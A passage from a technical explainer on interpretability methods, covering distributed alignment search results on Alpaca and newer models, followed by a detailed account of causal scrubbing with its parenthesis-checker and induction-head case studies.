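| Lower bound | Whether the price is above the lower bound | 90% | About 50% |
| Both bounds | The result of each comparison | 86% | About 50% |
| Midpoint | The middle of the range | 70% | About 60% |
| Range | The range itself | 72% | About 60% |

For example, suppose the base input has a price of $1.50 and a range of $2.50 to $7.50, and the source input has a price of $9.50 and a range of $3.50 to $8.50. Both answers are "no". But the source price is above its lower bound, so swapping in the result of that comparison should change the base's answer to "yes". The learned subspaces typically used 5–10% of the layer's dimensions.

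The results favour comparison with the bounds, but they are weaker evidence against the other two algorithms because the team searched only from the first digit of the price onwards. Alpaca reads the range before the price, so it could store the midpoint or the range at an earlier word and retrieve it later.

The team then checked whether the alignments carried over to other prompts. A rotation trained on the range $5.49 to $8.49 scored 94% there and 95% on $2.51 to $5.51, about the same as Alpaca's accuracy on each. The best IIA for the two-bound algorithm was 83% when irrelevant sentences such as "Fireflies choreograph nightly light shows" preceded the instructions. It was also 83% when the instructions asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no", although scores fell in the top layers at the last position, close to the output. These tests all vary one simple task, but they make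 it unlikely that the rotation merely exploited a particular wording or pair of answer words.

IIA reached 71% even on questions that Alpaca answered wrongly. The two-bound algorithm always gives the right answer, so it cannot explain the errors. The team took the score as a sign that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these questions and narrowly misses the answer.

### Newer language models

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses Boundless DAS to compare three explanations of how models choose pronouns. In one example, the text refers to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she", and the model must choose the next pronoun for the technician. The model would choose "they" if it links the technician to their stated pronoun, "she" if it repeats the latest pronoun, and "he" if it follows a stereotype.

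They applied the method to six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. In each model's best layer, IIA was 62–100% for the stated pronoun, 64–100% for the latest pronoun and 60–90% for the stereotype. These best scores are somewhat optimistic because the team chose the layer using the same held-out 20% of the data that it used for evaluation. Two mechanisms can also both score well because they predict the same pronoun.

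To separate the mechanisms, the team built datasets in which two of them share a source and the third has a different one. They then froze each rotation and tested it on all three datasets. On the dataset that isolates the latest pronoun, the rotation trained for that mechanism scored 68–99%, while the other two scored 14–63%. But on the dataset that isolates the stereotype, the stereotype and stated-pronoun rotations scored within seven points of each other in four of the six models. These results support only two separable subspaces, one for the latest pronoun and one that the other mechanisms share, although the paper's conclusion describes three.

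The paper also reports that a mixture of the three mechanisms accounts for 91–99.5% of model behaviour. This figure comes from a separate analysis that swaps whole activations instead of using the learned rotations. The percentage measures how closely the predicted pronoun probabilities match the real ones. On this measure, the stereotype alone scores 87–99%.

A hypothesized algorithm can also account for a model's mistakes. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) tested such an algorithm in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asking Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. For near-ties in metric length, the exact difference explained only 2% of the variation in one Qwen3 model's preferences, while two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%. Intervening on subspaces aligned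 with the number and unit differences shifted the models' answers in the expected direction, which is weaker evidence than an exact match with the algorithm's output.

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) found that probes could read the carry digits of an addition problem from the activations of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, but that swapping a carry usually did not produce the predicted answer. Dalton used Boundless DAS to make the swaps, in problems where changing the carry should change only one digit of the answer. On 64 held-out pairs, the model gave the predicted answer in 12.5% of cases, and an earlier training checkpoint did so in 1.6%. The model may not use a carry in this way, but Dalton notes that the search may also have covered the wrong place, or that the carry may not be encoded linearly.

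### When the test is also a fit

An interchange intervention at a location chosen in advance can fail. DAS is trained to find a location where the swaps succeed as often as possible, so a high IIA partly reflects how well that training worked. For Alpaca, the full rotation has 16.8 million parameters and was trained on 20,000 examples.

Wu and colleagues tested how well such a fit can do without a real mechanism by running Boundless DAS on an untrained model with the same architecture. The model could not do the price task at all, yet the alignment reached an IIA of up to 69%, compared with 66% for always giving the most common answer. The alignment fell to 0% on their tests with new ranges, contexts and answer words, while Alpaca's alignments held up, so the transfer tests were more informative here than the score on the original task.

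Testing on new pairs of the same kind is a weaker check. It detects a rotation that has memorised its training examples, but not one that pushes every example towards the desired answer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows how this can happen. Suppose the source activation differs from the base by one unit along one axis only, and the score for the source's answer rises by one for each unit along either that axis or a second, perpendicular one. Copying the whole activation raises the score by 1. Copying only the part along a direction 22.5° from the first axis, towards the second, moves the activation by 0.85 along the first axis and 0.35 along the second, which raises the score by 1.21. The partial copy has a larger effect because it changes the activation along the second axis, where the source and base don't differ.

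Training with cross-entropy favors such directions, because the loss keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained one-dimensional DAS subspaces just before the output of fourteen language models. The learned direction had a larger effect than copying the whole activation in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction could. Its median effect was 1.6 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. When they instead trained the directions to match the effect of copying the whole activation, the median difference was only 3%, so the excess came mostly from the training objective.

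The learned direction's excess effect mostly remained on held-out data. On test prompts from RAVEL, a benchmark about facts such as which language people speak in a city, the learned direction still had the larger effect in 223 of 224 cases. The excess often disappeared when the test sentences were constructed differently from the training sentences.

Inside a network, the same problem can make an unimportant location look important. In one small Qwen model that judged a film review, copying the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 had 9% of the effect of replacing the entire input. Copying only the DAS direction there had 86%. IIA measures only whether the answer is right, so it may not show how far a direction overshoots. An exaggerated effect can still raise IIA by turning failed swaps into successes. Copying the whole activation is therefore a useful control that requires no training.

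Some recent studies include such comparisons. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compares each learned subspace on held-out prompts with five random subspaces of the same size, with the whole activation, and with everything outside the subspace. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) trains a control on the same sentences with flipped labels. None of these controls guarantees that a learned direction uses the network's normal mechanism. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) found that DAS can succeed through pathways the network does not ordinarily use.

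A more demanding check is to predict the result of a swap that DAS was not trained on. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did this in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, using Llama-3.1-8B and questions such as "what month is six months after August?" DAS could swap the starting month with nearly 100% IIA just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after the MLP, IIA fell by about 80 points, while the resulting month became available to swap. This suggested that the MLP combines the two inputs. Plain addition showed the same pattern, so the team hypothesized that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later converts 14 to February.

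They had trained the subspaces for months and for addition separately. If the hypothesis is right, copying from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should make the model answer "February". At layer 18, these swaps succeeded about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without intervention. Copying from a month question into an addition problem produced either the predicted sum or a number exactly 100 too high in over 60% of cases, and never produced a month. No rotation had been trained on swaps between the two tasks, so these results are much harder to explain as a product of fitting the rotations.

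## How causal scrubbing turns a hypothesis into one number

An interchange intervention tests one or a few variables, so a researcher with a larger algorithm gets a separate accuracy score (IIA) for each part. Causal scrubbing tests the whole hypothesis at once. On every run, it replaces as many activations as the hypothesis permits, and a single score measures how much of the network's performance remains. Buck Shlegeris, who co-developed causal scrubbing at Redwood Research, later called this single number the method's core contribution and doubted that a simpler procedure could have produced one.

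### The three parts of a hypothesis

The researcher first chooses a dataset and a function *f* whose average over that dataset they want to explain. Usually *f* runs the network on an input and computes the loss against the correct label, so the behaviour to explain is the network's low average loss. The researcher can narrow the behaviour by restricting the dataset. For example, to study how a language model continues repeated text, they can keep only prompts that contain some pair of tokens AB and end in A, where the correct next token is B.

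A hypothesis about the behaviour consists of three things, written (*G*, *I*, *c*):

- *G* is a computational graph that computes *f*. It can be any rewriting of the network that gives the same result on every input in the dataset.
- *I* is the interpretation, a smaller graph whose nodes are meaningful variables. This is the hypothesized algorithm.
- *c* is the correspondence, which matches each node of *I* to a node of *G*. This is the alignment.

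The correspondence must map each node of *I* to a different node of *G*. Wherever *I* has an edge, *G* must have one between the matching nodes, so a hypothesis can't include a connection that the network lacks. Any node or edge of *G* without a counterpart in *I* counts as unimportant.

Redwood Research illustrates this with a network that takes three numbers and has to answer true or false. Components A, B and C read the numbers, and D combines their outputs. According to the hypothesis, A computes whether *x*₁ > 3, B computes whether *x*₂ > 3, D computes whether at least one of these is true, and C and *x*₃ don't matter. If this rule gives the wrong answer on some inputs, the hypothesis implies that the network gets them wrong too.

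Causal scrubbing tests only whether A's activations are interchangeable between any two inputs on which *x*₁ > 3 has the same truth value. As with interchange interventions, the researcher doesn't have to say which activation of A means "true".

### Rewriting the network

Researchers usually rewrite a network's graph before testing it. If two later components use the same attention head for different purposes, researchers can draw the head twice and match each copy to a different variable. If several components compute one variable together, researchers can merge those components into a single node. They can also split an activation into the part inside some subspace and the part outside it, and hypothesize that only the part inside matters. They can therefore scrub a network using a subspace found by DAS.

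Another useful rewriting splits a component's output into a guess and a remainder. For an MLP, this is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = g(x) + \big(\mathrm{MLP}(x) - g(x)\big)$$

where *g* is the researcher's guess at what the MLP computes. The equation is true for any *g*, so the rewritten network behaves exactly like the original. The hypothesis is that the remainder, in the large brackets, is unimportant.

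Suppose we guess that a component outputs twice the number of open brackets in a text. If it outputs 10.3 on a text with five open brackets, the guess predicts 10 and leaves a remainder of 0.3. Scrubbing can replace this remainder with one from another text, such as −0.4, which changes the output to 10 − 0.4 = 9.6. If the guess is good, the remainders are small and contain little useful information, so replacing them does little harm. Performance falls when a bad guess leaves information the network needs in the remainder.

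*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the Redwood text by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, calls the freedom to rewrite one of the biggest theoretical problems with the approach. The only requirement is that the outputs stay the same, so a lookup table that lists the network's output for every input in the dataset would qualify. A hypothesis about the table could pass without describing any step that the network performs. Readers of a causal scrubbing result therefore need to check that the nodes of *G* still correspond to things the network computes.

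### The algorithm, step by step

In the example, the hypothesis permits two kinds of replacement. One replaces an activation with the activation from another input that gives the corresponding variable the same value. Suppose the inputs are (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), both with the label "true". Since 5 and 8 are both greater than 3, we can run the network on (5, 6, 7) but give A the activation it has on (8, 0, 4). We can't do the same for B, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. We can do it for D, because in each input at least one of the first two numbers is greater than 3.

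The other kind replaces whatever is unimportant under the hypothesis with its value on an arbitrary input. It replaces the activation of C, *x*₂ and *x*₃ where they feed into A, and *x*₁ and *x*₃ where they feed into B.

Causal scrubbing makes both kinds of replacement everywhere it can. It starts from the output and works back towards the input:

```
scrub(v, ref):                  # v is a variable in I
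    n = c(v)                    # the node of G that should hold v
    if n is the input: return ref
    other = random input from the dataset
    for each node p that feeds n in G:
        if p matches a variable u that feeds v in I:
            new = random input with the same value of u as ref
            value[p] = scrub(u, new)
        else:
            value[p] = activation of p on other
    return the result of n, computed from these values
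```

To score a hypothesis, we draw a random reference input, call `scrub` on the output node, and record the loss it returns. We repeat this many times and average the losses.

Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7), with the label "true". The output node compares D with the label. The label stays "true", and D can use any input on which at least one of the first two numbers is greater than 3. Suppose the algorithm draws (8, 0, 4) for D. A and B must now agree with this input, so A needs an input with *x*₁ > 3 and B needs one with *x*₂ ≤ 3. One possible outcome is the following.

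| Component | Input that agrees on its variable | Random input for the rest | What the component processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 2, 9) | (0, 7, 1) | (6, 7, 1) |
| B | (1, 2, 5) | (9, 4, 3) | (9, 2, 3) |
| C | – | (2, 1, 8) | (2, 1, 8) |

If the hypothesis is right, A's activation now represents "true" and B's represents "false", so D should still produce "true". The network has used pieces of five inputs, none of which is the reference input. B's result has changed from "true" on the reference input, where *x*₂ = 6, to "false". The hypothesis permits this change because D needs only one of the two conditions to be true.

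Suppose the researcher has swapped the roles of A and B, and A actually computes *x*₂ > 3 while B computes *x*₁ > 3. In this draw, A would process a 7 and B would process a 9, and the answer would still be "true". But both numbers come from random inputs, so over many draws the network's answers would be unrelated to the labels, and the mistake would show up in the average loss.

In the table, A receives *x*₂ and *x*₃ from the same random input because Redwood Research uses one random input for all the unimportant nodes that feed a given node. If each had its own, the result would depend on how the researcher drew the graph. For example, splitting an attention layer from one node into twelve heads would increase the number of random inputs from one to twelve. To test the stronger claim that the unimportant nodes don't matter even in unusual combinations, a researcher can rewrite the graph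 so that those nodes receive separate inputs.

### How random the scrubbed inputs are

Despite the mixing, D always receives results for A and B that occur together on a real input, such as (8, 0, 4). These inputs also follow the dataset's distribution, because the algorithm starts from a random input, notes the value of a variable, and draws at random from all the inputs with that value. The combination "A true, B false" therefore reaches D as often as it occurs in the dataset.

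Chan and colleagues prove that causal scrubbing is the most random way to choose inputs that preserves these combinations at every step of *I*. They measure randomness as entropy, the average number of bits needed to record an outcome, and find that

$$H(\text{scrubbed inputs}) = H(\text{output of } I) + \sum_{v}\big(H(\text{inputs to } v) - H(\text{output of } v)\big)$$

The sum adds up the information discarded at each step in the interpretation. For this sum, the interpretation includes the unimportant nodes as variables with only one possible value. If the numbers in the example are random digits, the two results that feed D contain 1.94 bits between them, and the answer to "is at least one true?" contains 0.63. The step therefore discards 1.31 bits, which causal scrubbing replaces with the same amount of randomness.

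A less detailed hypothesis allows less of this randomness. If a researcher treated the whole example network as one node that computes "*x*₁ > 3 or *x*₂ > 3", causal scrubbing could only swap the network's outputs between inputs where the rule gives the same result.

### One copy of the input for every path

The algorithm can run one component on different inputs, depending on which later component reads its output. Suppose an early attention head Q feeds both a later head S and the output T, while S also reads the input directly and feeds T. The hypothesis is that S uses Q to find the position of a name, but that Q's direct effect on T doesn't matter. To test this, we give T Q's activation on a random input, and give S Q's activation on an input with the name in the same position. The original graph can't do this because Q has only one activation at a time.

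*Treeification* solves this by redrawing the graph as a tree, with a separate copy of the input for every path to the output. This network has three paths: input–Q–T, input–Q–S–T and input–S–T, so the tree has three copies of the input and two copies of Q. When all the copies of the input are the same, the tree gives the same output as the original network. Replacing an activation in the tree is the same as changing every copy of the input that leads to it, so causal scrubbing amounts to running the tree on a mixture of inputs. The pseudocode does this one path at a time, without building the tree.

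However, the number of paths can grow exponentially. In a transformer, a path can go through one of a layer's attention heads or skip them all, then go through the MLP or skip it. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, which gives 13 × 2 = 26 routes through each layer and 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, paths from input to output, even before we distinguish between token positions.

A hypothesis rarely needs a separate input for every path through the model, because causal scrubbing follows only the paths that appear in *I*. All the unimportant nodes that feed a given node share one ordinary run. Redwood Research's most detailed hypothesis about a three-layer transformer that checks whether parentheses balance used up to 51 inputs. Two attention heads took 4 inputs each, a third took 42 (one for each position in the sequence), and everything else shared one. But the team acknowledged in reply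 to a reader that the computation can still grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

Testing only which paths matter, without specifying what information they carry, takes less compute. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops path patching for this purpose and describes it as efficient enough for real models. Causal scrubbing also tests the components that the hypothesis treats as important. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that causal scrubbing resamples activations both inside and outside the proposed circuit.

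### Resampling or averaging

Causal scrubbing resamples unimportant activations rather than setting them to zero or to their average. Redwood Research chose resampling because it takes "unimportant" to mean that the network may rely on an activation having its usual range of values, but not on the information it carries about the current input. This is more plausible than claiming that the network never uses the activation at all, which would imply that a researcher could replace it with an enormous number without effect. Doing so would usually wreck the network's performance. Resampling tests the more plausible claim because it keeps the usual values but breaks their connection to the input.

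Replacing activations with zeros or averages also causes three more specific problems. The most familiar is that it can put the network in an off-distribution state. For example, if a component always outputs 1 or −1, each half the time, its average is 0, which it never produces.

They can also shift the output in a way unrelated to the information lost. Suppose a network estimates house prices, and setting one component to its average happens to raise every estimate. This makes the component look useful on houses that the network normally overprices and harmful on houses that it underprices.

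The most serious problem is that replacing an activation with a constant can make a component look unimportant when the network uses it. Redwood Research imagines a network with modules M1, M2 and M3, trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The network normally uses M1 and M2, but it has learned to use M3 whenever M2 is off. Setting M2 to zero makes the network use M3 instead, so performance barely changes. Replacing M2's activation with its activation on another input makes performance fall, because M2 still appears to be on but supplies the wrong information.

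Backups like M3 exist in real networks, and the replacement value affects how easily researchers find them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the attention heads of GPT-2 small by how likely they are to be backups in the indirect object identification task. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a ranking based on ablating one head at a time scored 0.60 with zeros, 0.75 with averages and 0.69 with resampled activations. The paper's own method scored 0.94–0.97 with every kind of replacement tested. Resampling alone doesn't solve the problem of backups, and the design of the experiment mattered more here than the replacement value.

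Averages remain popular. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zeros for its main experiments, concedes that zero is an arbitrary value for a network, and repeats the experiments with averages. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) defend averages most directly, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. This OpenAI team trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has few connections. For each of 20 simple Python tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with every other node fixed at its average.

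The team accepts that its circuits don't meet the standard of causal scrubbing. In early tests, they found it much harder to get a circuit to work with resampled activations outside it than with averages. Their version of resampling was also demanding, because it drew activations from all of the network's training data and not only from the task. But they argue that using averages is "not so bad", and they answer the three problems in turn:

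- An off-distribution average matters only if the circuit depends on the nodes outside it. Even then, it should harm performance much more often than help.
- Unpredictable shifts in the output add noise and probably make circuits look worse, not better.
- To reduce the risk that a constant hides something important, they also ablate the circuit itself and confirm that performance collapses.

The first two answers are convincing for the team's main question, whether a small circuit can do the task by itself. If averages usually make a circuit look worse, a circuit that still works has passed a fair test. The third answer is weaker, as the dropout example shows. A circuit of M1 and M3 would work with M2 fixed at its average, and ablating M1 and M3 would ruin performance because the network needs M1. The circuit passes both checks, even though the network normally uses M2 and not M3.

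Fixing a component at its average output can also make a circuit look better than it is, because this removes noise. Suppose a network answers "yes" when the total of two components is positive. One component correctly outputs 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and the other adds −1.5, 0 or 1.5 at random. The network is right two-thirds of the time. If we fix the noisy component at its average of 0, the network is always right. If we resample it instead, accuracy stays at two-thirds, which is the behaviour we set out to explain.

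Gao and colleagues agree that full confidence in a circuit will ultimately require some variant of causal scrubbing. They also point out that patching activations between two prompts that differ in only one respect, as many studies do, can miss part of a circuit. In one of their tasks, the network has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching between them would never reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name. Causal scrubbing avoids this gap if the dataset contains many names, but it still can't detect a dependence on something that is the same throughout the dataset.

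### Loss recovered

After scrubbing, we have an average loss, but a loss of 0.5, for example, could be excellent on one task and terrible on another. Redwood Research therefore places it on a scale between two reference points:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{network}}} \times 100\%$$

$L_{\text{network}}$ is the loss of the intact network, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss after scrubbing, and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the intact network's loss against randomly shuffled labels. Two trivial hypotheses give the ends of the scale: that the network's answers have nothing to do with the input, which scores 0%, and that the whole network is one node that gives the right answer, which scores 100% if the network makes no mistakes.

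The example with three numbers shows how the scale works. Suppose the numbers are random digits, the network follows the hypothesis perfectly, and the loss is the share of wrong answers. Shuffling the labels makes 26.9% of the answers wrong, since most labels are "true". Three hypotheses score as follows.

| Hypothesis | Wrong answers after scrubbing | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| A computes *x*₁ > 3 and B computes *x*₂ > 3 | 0% | 100% |
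| Only A matters, and it computes *x*₁ > 3 | 19.2% | 29% |
| A computes *x*₂ > 3 and B computes *x*₁ > 3 | 26.9% | 0% |

With the second hypothesis, the network still gets 81% of the answers right, but the hypothesis recovers only 29% of the loss. Chan and colleagues say that the percentage of loss recovered is mainly useful for comparing hypotheses about the same behaviour, and isn't very meaningful as a fraction. It can be negative, if scrubbing does more damage than shuffling the labels, and it can exceed 100%.

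Shuffled labels are an easy baseline to beat when a network is confident, because log loss, the usual measure, penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The parenthesis checker has a loss of 0.0003, which rises to 4.30 with shuffled labels. About 26% of the sequences in the dataset are balanced. A program that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.57, which is 87% of the way from the shuffled loss to the network's. Redwood Research chose the shuffled baseline because it wants to explain why the network makes its guesses, including how confident they are, and an uninformed but cautious guesser doesn't share that confidence. On this scale, though, even a hypothesis that scores 80% has a higher loss than the constant guess.

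Other papers use similar formulas with different baselines. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines the faithfulness of a circuit as

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{network}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

where *m* is a measure of performance, and "nothing" is the network with every node set to its average. The top of the scale is again the intact network, but the bottom is a network that has lost all information about its input. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.8 and a hypothesis that recovers 80% of the loss are therefore not equally good explanations.

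Loss recovered also compares averages rather than individual answers, so the scrubbed network can answer many inputs differently and still get a high score. Redwood Research accepts this because part of a network's behaviour may be noise, and a test that compared every answer would require researchers to explain the noise too. One member of the team later described the score as how well the network would perform if it relied only on the input patterns named in the explanation. The same researcher was unsure whether any particular value should count as good.

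### What the algorithm can't swap

Causal scrubbing exchanges activations only between inputs that agree exactly on a variable. This suits variables with two possible values, such as "*x*₁ > 3", but works poorly for continuous quantities. If a component stores a temperature, its activations at 20.31 and 20.32 degrees should be nearly interchangeable, but causal scrubbing doesn't swap them. If every temperature in the dataset is different, each input matches only itself, so causal scrubbing replaces the component's activation with an identical one and tests nothing.

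Causal scrubbing requires perfect agreement between swapped inputs but allows hypotheses that preserve performance imperfectly, which Redwood Research considers inconsistent. The team has experimented with a generalised version in which a hypothesis assigns a probability to each swap, so that closer values are swapped more often. Hypotheses then vary continuously, so researchers could search for good ones by gradient descent. But the team hasn't settled some basic questions, such as how to combine two hypotheses into one.

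Even with exact values, a dataset may not contain the inputs that a test needs. Redwood Research gives the example of a hypothesis about texts with a certain first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a certain last name at positions 13, 46 and 234. There is probably only one such text on the web. Much simpler variables can cause the same problem. A variable that records ten independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false, has 1,024 possible values, so in a dataset of 1,000 inputs, about 38% would match no other input. Researchers can avoid this by generating matching inputs instead of searching for them, which is easy for sequences of parentheses but much harder for natural text.

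A reader suggested adding swaps that should change the network's answer. A member of the team replied that this might be a good idea, but worried that such swaps could push the network far enough off-distribution to make a correct hypothesis fail.

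## What causal scrubbing found when applied to real explanations

Redwood Research published causal scrubbing with two worked examples, one on a network that checks whether parentheses are balanced and one on a small language model that continues repeated text. In both, an existing explanation was incomplete, and the method's scores helped the team find what was missing.

### The parenthesis checker

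The network is a transformer with three layers and two attention heads per layer. It classifies sequences of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, and correctly classifies 99.99% of random sequences. Its training data also included sequences designed to be tricky. The team explained only its behaviour on random sequences, because the network is less accurate on the tricky ones.

A sequence of parentheses is balanced if it passes two tests. The count test requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. For the horizon test, we read from right to left, and the opening parentheses must never outnumber the closing ones. For example, `())(()` has three of each, so it passes the count test. But it fails the horizon test because its last three characters, `(()`, have two opening parentheses and only one closing one.

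Based on earlier work, the team believed that the network carries out both tests. One first-layer head, here called the averaging head, computes, for each position, the share of opening parentheses from there to the end. MLPs then check whether this share is exactly half at the first position and no more than half at every position. Two later heads, the counting heads, carry the result of the count test to the position where the network outputs its answer. A third later head, the horizon head, checks whether any position failed the horizon test.

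The team tested this account as three claims:

1. Only the counting heads and the horizon head send important information directly to the output.
2. The counting heads rely on the averaging head's output at the first position, and on whether the first parenthesis is an opening one.
3. The horizon head combines a separate horizon result from each position.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
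|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Claim 1 | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Claims 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Claims 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| All three claims | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The first version of claim 1, that the counting heads just check for equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, scored only 88%. It implied that their activations on `)()(` and on a balanced sequence were interchangeable. But these heads also signal imbalance when a sequence starts with a closing parenthesis, so the swap pushed the network towards the wrong answer. When the team added this condition to the hypothesis, the loss on balanced sequences fell from 1.31 to 0.65.

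The team remarked that nobody could have told from the 88% alone that the claim needed correcting. The two versions of the count test agree on most sequences, so a hypothesis that names the wrong one can still score well. The team found the mistake only by comparing two hypotheses.

Comparing scores also shows how much a particular claim contributes to a score. Claims 1 and 2 together recover 88%. When the team replaced the averaging head's output on the paths to the counting heads with its output on a random sequence, the score was still 84%. The averaging head matters to the counting heads, but that part of claim 2 accounts for only four of the 88 points.

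### Why more specific hypotheses score lower

Each added claim permits more replacements. These replacements do no harm if the claim is exactly right, but if it is slightly wrong, each one is another chance for the error to affect the answer.

Claim 3 is especially exposed to this. Under this claim, causal scrubbing can draw the horizon head's input at each position from a different sequence, as long as the horizon result at that position is the same. The head responds to a failure anywhere, so one misleading input can change "balanced" to "unbalanced". If each input had a 2% chance of being misleading, a sequence of 40 would contain at least one misleading input about 55% of the time. In the first version of this test, the score was 77%, and the loss on balanced sequences reached 3.61.

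To improve the score, the team looked again at the averaging head. They had assumed that it attends only to the current position and later ones, but it also gives some weight to earlier ones. Correcting the formula for the average raised the score to 84%. The algorithm gives the right answer for every sequence with either formula, so the team could not have chosen between them by looking at its answers.

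The final hypothesis has a loss of 1.22, almost exactly the sum of the losses of the two hypotheses it combines (0.53 and 0.68). The team also had evidence of a path that the hypothesis leaves out. Another head in the second layer seems to detect some horizon failures and pass them to a counting head, which would explain why that counting head flags about half of the sequences that fail only the horizon test.

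A more specific hypothesis can sometimes score higher. When the team split the horizon head's input at each position into several terms and drew each from a different sequence, the score rose from 77% to 84%. The team considered this increase unjustified because mixing terms from several sequences had diluted the misleading signals. The hypothesis also allowed all the terms to be drawn from one sequence, which gives the lower score.

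### Worse than a constant guess

After publication, a member of the team pointed out that the 72% result comes with a loss of 1.22, more than twice the 0.573 loss from always guessing 26%. Claim 1 alone clearly beats that guess, claims 1 and 2 together barely beat it, and both hypotheses that include claim 3 do worse than it.

The explanation does better on accuracy than on loss. The scrubbed network classifies 82% of the sequences correctly, compared with about 74% for always answering "unbalanced". The scrubbed network therefore still has useful information about the sequence, and its loss is high because it is often very confident when wrong. The team member expected that adjusting its confidence would bring the loss well below that of the constant guess, but didn't report trying this.

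Tao Lin, who wrote the software for the project, replied that without much more justification, outsiders had little reason to care about results worse than a constant guess. "72% recovered" makes the explanation sound far more complete than it is, though the result doesn't make the explanation worthless.

### Induction heads

The second case concerns induction heads, attention heads that help a language model continue a pattern it has already seen. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" appears again, an induction head at that position attends to the earlier "ley", which makes the model more likely to predict "ley" next.

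An attention head finds where to copy from by comparing a *query*, computed at the current position, with a *key* at each earlier position. It then copies information, the *value*, mostly from the positions whose keys best match the query.

In the textbook account, the key comes from a *previous-token head* in the first layer, which copies each token's identity to the next position. The position of the first "ley" therefore records that "urs" came before it. The query at the second "urs" comes from that token alone and matches this record. The value comes from the token "ley" itself.

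*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022) tests this account in a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. The test texts came from the web and ended in tokens after which induction often helps predict the next token. Unlike on the scale for parentheses, 0% here is the model's loss when its two induction heads process an unrelated text (0.213), and 100% is the intact model's loss (0.160). The scores therefore measure how much of the induction heads' contribution is preserved, not how much of the model's overall performance.

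The team scrubbed the query, key and value separately and then all together. They revised the hypothesis five times.

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Add the average effect of first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Match up to three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leave four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
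| 4. Simplify three of those heads and scrub the fourth | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. Allow for exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

In every row, the combined score is within two points of the product of the other three. For the textbook account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36. The induction heads need all three parts to work, so moderate errors in each part combine into a large one.

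The first revision accounts for the effect of other first-layer heads. Many of them attend partly to the current position, so they add a transformed copy of the token to the residual stream in a predictable way before the induction heads read it. The revised hypothesis includes this effect, but the heads' attention patterns come from an unrelated text. The score rose from 35% to 62%, so the induction heads evidently rely on these transformed copies as well as on the original token.

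The second revision lets the query and key use the current token and the two before it. In the example, both "D" and "urs" match the earlier text, which is stronger evidence that "ley" comes next than a match on "urs" alone. This raised the score to 76%.

The team then noticed that three first-layer heads attend to every copy of the current token. For example, at a mention of "Democratic", one of them also attends to all the earlier mentions. Attending to a copy has the same effect as attending to the current token, because first-layer heads receive only the tokens themselves as input. But the copies are in different places in different texts, so an attention pattern from an unrelated text points the head to the wrong words. Leaving these three heads and the previous-token head intact gave the highest score, 91%, but made the hypothesis vaguer.

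The fourth revision makes the hypothesis specific again. It treats the three heads as if they always attended to the current token, and scrubs the difference between the output they would then produce and their real output. It also scrubs the previous-token head's attention pattern again. The score fell only to 86%, so this simple description of the three heads is nearly right.

The previous-token head does not always attend to the previous token. At "ve" in "I've", for example, it skips the apostrophe and attends to "I". The last revision sorts positions into typical and atypical groups, using a crude rule based on quotation marks, "a", "an", "to" and full stops, and swaps attention patterns only within each group. This brought the score to 89%.

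These results show that the textbook account of these two heads is incomplete, but they don't rule out its mechanism. *Some common confusion about induction heads* describes the two-head mechanism as the minimal way to build an induction head, and cites the scrubbing results as evidence that real ones can match longer sequences. Redwood Research had asked some of the researchers behind a well-known paper on induction heads to guess the score for the textbook account. Their guesses were roughly right, so they evidently didn't think the account was complete.

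Apart from the rule about typical positions, the hypotheses mostly specify which paths through the model carry useful information, not what that information is. A high score, such as the 89%, therefore supports their account of which connections are important, but the hypotheses leave much of the algorithm unspecified.

### Indirect object identification

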